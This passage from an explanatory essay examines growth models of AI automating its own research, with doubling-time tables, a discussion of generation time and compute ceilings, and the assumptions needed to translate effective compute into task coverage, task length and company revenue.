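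Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is greater than 0 and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant. A then rises by the same amount each year, so if it doubles in the first year, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Ten doublings, or about 3 OOMs, take more than a thousand years. The growth rate falls from the start even though the equation has no ceiling. In practice, technology has often improved steadily because the number of researchers has grown.

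AI could change this by doing the research itself. If C is the computing power available for research and A is how efficiently AI uses it, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held constant, each doubling of A takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if β is greater than λ. Researchers who disagree slightly about these exponents can get very different forecasts.

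The AI Futures Project's December model makes a similar comparison. It considers how quickly AI could speed up its own research, once it has fully automated that research, through better research taste alone. In the median case, each doubling of the speedup takes 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get faster. Applying such changes to effective compute shows how much they matter. Growth of 1 OOM a year means one doubling every 3.6 months, and 12 OOMs is about 40 doublings:

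| Each doubling takes | Time to gain 3 OOMs | Time to gain 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 8 years | 2,200 years |
| The same time | 3 years | 12 years |
| 20% less time than the last | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |

If doublings keep getting slower, AI does not get near a ceiling 12 OOMs away, so the ceiling's exact height does not affect the forecast. More chips would speed up progress in the first row, but probably not enough to change that conclusion. If doublings keep getting faster, AI gains the last 9 OOMs in about two months, and a ceiling may be the only thing that stops further gains.

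But the last row is too fast to be realistic. Its fortieth doubling would take 26 minutes, while training a large model takes weeks or months. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a round could never take less than a month and each one still brought a single doubling, gaining 12 OOMs would take about four years instead of 1.5. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, very fast progress became less likely.

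Ord doesn't think anyone in the field expects AI's abilities to become infinite, even if a model's equation reaches infinity on some date. The equation may describe progress well over many orders of magnitude and then fail near an upper limit, much as exponential growth describes the early part of an S-curve. If so, a ceiling is compatible with an intelligence explosion, and the date is only the point by which something the model leaves out must have started to limit progress.

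### From computing to ability

Most of these calculations estimate a limit on effective compute, but people usually want to know what AI will be able to do. To predict that, a forecaster has to assume how much ability each extra order of magnitude of effective compute adds. Ord points out that many recent models avoid this assumption by letting A stand for efficiency, so they describe a rapid increase in the amount of AI labour rather than in AI's intelligence. A forecaster can't infer how good AI researchers could become from a limit on how efficiently a company can run them.

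Even the definition of effective compute depends on a measure of ability. Software counts as ten times better if it produces an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, which requires some way to judge whether two models are equally capable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this and calls the idea that one figure for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses a single guess to relate training compute to capability. It estimates that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) as much effective compute to train as AI that can readily do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly over that gap, a limit on effective training compute 2 orders of magnitude above the 20 percent level would stop AI at 60 percent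 of tasks. If the true gap is only 2 orders of magnitude, the same limit would let AI do all of them.

Forecasts based on task length are just as sensitive. At the growth rates of recent years, the length of task that AI can complete half the time doubles with every 0.37 OOMs of effective compute. Starting from 16 hours, METR's figure for the best models in May 2026, a ceiling 2 OOMs away could mean:

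| Effective compute needed for each further doubling | Longest task at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 20% more than for the last | 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks |
| The same | 680 hours, or about four working months |
| 20% less than for the last | No limit |

In the last row, all future doublings, however many there are, add up to only 1.85 OOMs, so AI could complete tasks of any length before it reached the ceiling. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's December model for relying heavily on this assumption. Changing it could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

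The AI Futures Project has since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, but this measure also needs an assumption about a ceiling. The model uses an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do as effective compute grows. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100 percent, AI would approach full automation of coding but never reach it. The forecasters consider that unrealistic, so they set the curve to pass 100 percent before it levels off. The choice is reasonable, but it assumes that no coding task will remain out of AI's reach however much effective compute grows.

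Forecasting economic effects requires a further assumption. The project treats each OOM of effective compute as adding a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, and the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. If effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year, revenue therefore grows roughly tenfold with each OOM. After four more OOMs, a company that earns $50 billion a year would earn more than the world economy now produces. Unless the world economy grew enormously, the link between capability and revenue would have to weaken before then, even if effective compute could grow by another 8 OOMs.
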